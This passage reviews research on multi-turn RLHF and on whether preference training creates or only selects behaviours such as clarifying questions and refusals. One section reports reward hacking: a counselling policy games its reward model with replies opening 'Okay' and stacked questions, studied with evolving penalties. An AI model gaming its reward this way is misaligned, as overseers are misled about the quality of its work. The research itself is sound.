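In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a judge compares two complete conversations and picks the better one, without scoring individual turns. The policy trains against its own conversations. The researchers proved that, in a simplified setting, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. They tested a practical version on simulated lessons in which a teacher guides a student through a topic, and it did better than versions of RLHF that judge one turn at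 a time. However, a single verdict on a whole lesson gives little indication of which turns made it better or worse.

REFUEL, from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), compares replies at one turn. The policy talks with a simulated user up to some point and writes two alternative replies, y and y′. The conversation then continues from each, which gives two returns. Training adjusts the policy until

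$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right]\approx G(y)-G(y')$$

This is the relation between probabilities and rewards in the ideal RLHF policy, with returns in place of single-turn rewards. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's training included no such continuations. REFUEL also trains the policy on conversations that the policy helped generate. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained this way outperformed Llama 3.1 70B in long dialogues, though the larger model also generated the user's turns.

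CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the results. The score combines how well the user's task turned out with a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for the number of tokens. Double-turn preferences and DialogGRPO also look ahead, but only to score clarifying questions. In a CollabLLM user study, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant's help. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the model it was based on, and people spent 10.4% less time. These results are better evidence than a simulated user's approval, because the participants had no part in the training reward.

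The benefit doesn't seem to extend to tasks that arrive in pieces. When Chen and colleagues tested CollabLLM on such tasks with a simulated user, it scored 43.3% on maths and 21.4% on code, slightly below its base model's 44.3% and 22.3%. Their own method reached 65.4% and 30.9%. CollabLLM probably didn't help because the simulated user eventually reveals every detail whether or not the model asks. Asking questions is useful when users would otherwise leave something out, but in this test the model mainly had to revise what it had already written.

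Work on agents suggests that whole-conversation rewards can also teach revision. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the final outcome of coding and navigation tasks, which mostly taught them to recover from mistakes. From the same starting situation, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in coding and 42.8% in navigation. Right after a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

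Chat models that get lost lack the ability to recover, and recovering takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained models lost much of their advantage over the original models and did worse than them on some tasks. A chat model with the same weakness would disappoint users who leave after one reply. The researchers got steadier results by varying the number of turns allowed during training.

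### Does multi-turn training stop reward hacking?

Training over several turns might also make a reward model harder to exploit. A reply that opens with "Okay" looks fine alone, but a reward model given four such replies in a row could score the last one lower. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* with a model that acts as a counsellor. Their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and they measured progress on a separate benchmark of simulated counselling sessions, where an AI judge gives scores from 1 to 6.

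In single-turn training, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The researchers then let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and used the average score as the reward. Again, the reward rose while the benchmark score fell.

This result doesn't rule out every whole-conversation reward, because the average still consists of judgements of single replies, and none of them measures whether the patient was better off at the end. If the reward model scores replies higher for containing a certain phrase, the policy can now collect that bonus four times. A reward based on the outcome would remove that incentive, though a policy could learn to exploit weaknesses in the simulated patient and the AI judge.

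One of the exploits was asking two or more questions in a single reply. UltraFeedback's preferences counted against questions, but its data come mostly from requests for answers, where a question looks like a delay. In counselling, asking about the patient's experience is a large part of the job, so psychologists would naturally prefer many replies that contain a question. Optimisation then exaggerates slight preferences in the labels, which can produce an assistant that never asks what a speech is for or a counsellor that asks three questions at once.

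The reward doesn't measure how useful a question is in either case. A question that asks several things at once can score well because it resembles good counselling, even if the patient can't answer all of it. DialogGRPO guards against this by capping the reward for new facts.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that change during training. Every few steps, another language model searches high-scoring replies for tricks that seem to raise the reward and writes a rule against each. A judge then deducts half a point for every rule a reply breaks. This kept the final benchmark score at 3.80 in single-turn training, and the score also stayed high in multi-turn training. The rules depend on a language model's judgment of good counselling, but two other AI judges confirmed the single-turn improvement.

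The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 preference pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the known tricks. They then trained a new policy with the revised reward model. The new policy's benchmark score rose and then fell, as before. Most of the tricks it found were new, but stacked questions reappeared.

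## Does RLHF create these behaviours or select them?

A base model can already produce a clarifying question, a refusal or a reply in French, because its training text contains many examples of people doing these things. SFT or a system message can make any of these behaviours more common without preference training. Only the difference in behaviour between the model before and after RLHF can be attributed to RLHF.

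On the selection view, preference training makes some existing behaviours more common and others rarer. The formula for the ideal policy fits this view because it reweights existing probabilities, so a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Lambert calls a version of this idea the elicitation theory, and compares post-training to a Formula 1 team that improves its car all season without changing the chassis. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed little except the post-training. He expects the theory to hold for light training recipes, but not for frontier models whose developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

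On the creation view, reinforcement learning can teach strategies that the starting model seldom or never produced. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the two sides disagree about replies too rare to appear in hundreds or thousands of samples.

### Reward and distance from the starting model

Bai and colleagues raised this question in 2022 because, for much of each training run, the reward rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. A policy that had gained one point of reward at a divergence of 4 nats would need to reach 16 nats to gain a second.

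Their explanation assumes that training has changed the policy by only a small amount, ε. Nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward, so a small change raises the reward in proportion to ε. KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows with ε². Together these give

$$\Delta r \propto \varepsilon,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \propto \varepsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

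A straight line therefore suggests that the policy is still close to where it began. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or only focuses the model on part of what it already does, a question they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They suggested making it precise by treating anything a model learns while the line stays straight as existing behaviour. They also noted a similarity to rejection sampling. That method generates N replies from the starting model and keeps the best k, for a divergence of log(N/k), so it can't produce anything that the starting model doesn't.

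The straight line relating reward to the square root of the divergence is weaker evidence for selection than it seems. If the rewards of a model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the exponential reweighting in the ideal policy raises the average reward by exactly σ√(2K) at a divergence of K, so the line would stay straight even far from the starting point. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to keeping the best of about 22,000 samples, and 50 nats to the best of about 5 × 10²¹. Some of that divergence goes into wording changes that hardly affect the reward, but selecting a reply that turns up once in 10²¹ samples is hard to distinguish from creating it.

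### Two experiments from 2023

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. In 65% of comparisons, people judged the model's replies at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The paper proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

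All 1,000 training examples were single exchanges. In six of ten live conversations, the model failed to follow the request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training data and held ten more conversations from the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Only 13 training examples were refusals, each declining all or part of a request and explaining why. The model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It recommended a drug to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog.

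These tests were tiny, and the researchers graded them themselves. Lambert objects that a few thousand examples can transform a model's scores on chat benchmarks without improving harder abilities, and that casual readers take the wrong lesson from the paper.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a system prompt and three sample exchanges instead of training them further. One of the exchanges answers a question about torturing a friend who stole with sympathy, advice and an ethical warning. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 out of 5 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight examples. Meta's RLHF-trained version scored 5.00.

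Lin and colleagues also took replies from the trained Llama 2 and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the trained model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". But the base model was continuing text that the trained model had begun, and any language model is likely to continue "I'm sorry, but I" with a refusal. The few tokens on which the models differ determine whether a reply refuses or asks a question.

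A mathematics experiment confirms that changing a few tokens can have a large effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own solutions but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

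In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. They estimated this length for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pretrained models could reach strong scores, but doing so could take megabytes or even gigabytes of additional information. Post-training reduced that amount by several orders of magnitude. This is compatible with Lambert's objection, since a base model can have an ability that takes a lot of additional information to bring out.

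### Success over many attempts

Researchers try to separate selection from creation by giving both the starting model and the trained model k attempts at each problem, and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only made good answers more frequent, the starting model should catch up with the trained one as k grows, but a gap should remain if training added something new.

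*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt, but the models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers also read the reasoning behind answers to 25 problems that the starting model rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

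*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for agents with a search tool. One set of 100 questions required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77, the RL-trained version solved 81, and a version fine-tuned on expert solutions to the problems used in RL training solved 73.

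The gain over the starting model is weak evidence that RL created new behaviour. After RL, the model solved five questions that the starting model had not and failed one that it had, a split that would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The starting model may also have been able to answer some of those five, since a question it answers correctly in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The evidence for an advantage over SFT is stronger, at nine questions to one. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment compares later training with earlier training, not with pretraining alone.

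Other results suggest when RL can create new abilities. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent trained with RL did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL adds real ability only if pretraining covered the task thinly and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL can build a new combined skill if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing behaviour.

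Zhu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views. Their agents, trained over many turns, beat the starting models however many attempts each was allowed. The starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but the complete sequences were improbable. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model takes the right one 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely to find by ordinary sampling. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds 35% of the time, and selection at each step has produced what looks like a new ability.

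### How far does this apply to conversation?

The difficulty with clarifying questions and refusals is knowing when to use them, whereas in mathematics it is finding an answer that a program can verify as correct. A model that asks a question in 5% of its replies, at random, will ask at least once in 96% of sets of 64 replies, and will almost certainly also answer directly at least once. It would therefore pass a many-attempts test on both clear and unclear requests, even though it couldn't tell them apart. A better test compares how often the model asks or refuses when it should with how often it does so when it shouldn't.

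Keeping to instructions over ten turns is closer to the agents' task, because success needs an unbroken run of good replies.

The training algorithm also matters, because PPO and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, while the preferred replies in DPO pairs can come from any source. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares GRPO, SFT and DPO for teaching a model to follow a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. GRPO achieved little because the model seldom sampled the right behaviour. SFT on conflicting examples added about six percentage points, and DPO gained the most. A preference method such as DPO can therefore introduce a rare behaviour if the examples come from outside the model.

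### Asking questions

Pretraining gives models the ability to ask clarifying questions, and ordinary preference training has done little to encourage them to use it. VagueBench showed that a prompt alone can make a model ask far more often. DPO, by contrast, made questions from Shaikh and colleagues' Mistral model match human ones less well.

Preference data can instead be written to encourage clarification. In *It Depends* (2025), DPO on about 1,400 examples moved a model's replies towards clarification and hedging in all five languages tested, but the number of correct replies stayed about the same. Selection would look like this, since the model clarified and hedged more often without getting better at judging when to do so.

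The best evidence on judgement comes from DialogGRPO, whose model learned when to ask mostly by imitation during SFT, and the reward only refined what it had learned. *CLAIM* (2026) assumes a similar split, using SFT to teach clarification and then optimising the policy to make its decisions on borderline requests more consistent.

### Declining requests

The evidence that SFT creates the behaviour is strongest for refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the released OLMo base model refuses hardly any harmful requests, while the SFT version and all later versions refuse nearly all of them.

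Preference training can then weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters and made copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Every copy then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO cut refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with text about harmful requests and how to correct unsafe replies.

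The two copies had refused about equally often after SFT, so pretraining had left a difference that no test at that stage revealed. A GRPO run that rewarded only correct arithmetic also reduced refusals, and the reduction was again smaller in the copy trained on safety text. The models were small and early in pretraining, and the final text had less effect as its share of the total fell.

DPO can increase refusals as well as reduce them. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Olmo 3 declined more factual questions after DPO than after SFT. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested whether models decline questions that an image can't answer. After DPO, two models declined 31% and 40% of the time and a third declined 89%, whereas SFT brought all three above 80%. SFT can thus teach a model to refuse, and preference training makes refusals more or less frequent depending on the data and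 the model.

### Keeping to instructions

Prompting alone works less well after the first turn of a conversation. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested Lin and colleagues' prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model scores out of 10.

| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
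| GPT-4 base model, prompted | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 after post-training | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base model, prompted | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after post-training | 8.27 | 7.73 |

The sample exchanges in the prompt had only one turn each. Adding two-turn examples raised the Llama base model's second-turn score to as much as 6.71, closing more than half of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues used the same examples either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, first-turn scores were almost identical, but fine-tuning scored clearly higher on the second turn. Together with LIMA's 30 dialogues and Meta's Ghost Attention, these results suggest that much of the basic skill comes from SFT. The table doesn't separate out what RLHF added, because the finished models had been through both SFT and RLHF.

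Reinforcement learning is most likely to create new behaviour in longer conversations. Zhu and colleagues' trained agents did no better than the starting models early in a task, but they did better in later turns. However, those agents were writing code and navigating grids, and nobody has shown the same effect in a chat model that must remember a word limit.

### Why outsiders can seldom name the stage

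Companies usually release a finished model, or only access to one, without the earlier versions. *Stick to What You Know* couldn't separate the training stages of Qwen 3, whose weights are public, because Qwen 3's developer hadn't published the data mixture or the intermediate versions. In a commercial chatbot, the system message and separate filters also affect what users see.

A few open families make comparison possible. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) and *Coopshift* (2026) list these among the models they used:

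| Family | Parameters | Versions available |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 | 8 billion | SFT, DPO, final (base: Llama 3.1) |
| Tülu 2 | 7 and 13 billion | SFT, DPO |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | SFT, DPO (base: Mistral) |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | Base, SFT, DPO |

All of them used DPO for the preference stage, so they reveal little about PPO with human labels, the method behind the first ChatGPT.

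The stages also differ in their data as well as their algorithm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces Olmo 3's data list, in which one safety dataset supplies 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 DPO pairs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage also added multi-turn pairs, so if the model converses better afterwards, the improvement may come from the new data rather than the method. The base model is not a clean starting point either, because *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its developers deliberately included instruction data in its training.

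Crediting SFT for a behaviour can also overlook the role of RLHF in training another model. Some of Olmo 3's SFT examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained on preferences. A model that learns to imitate GPT-4's refusals during SFT may be copying a habit that RLHF first produced in GPT-4.
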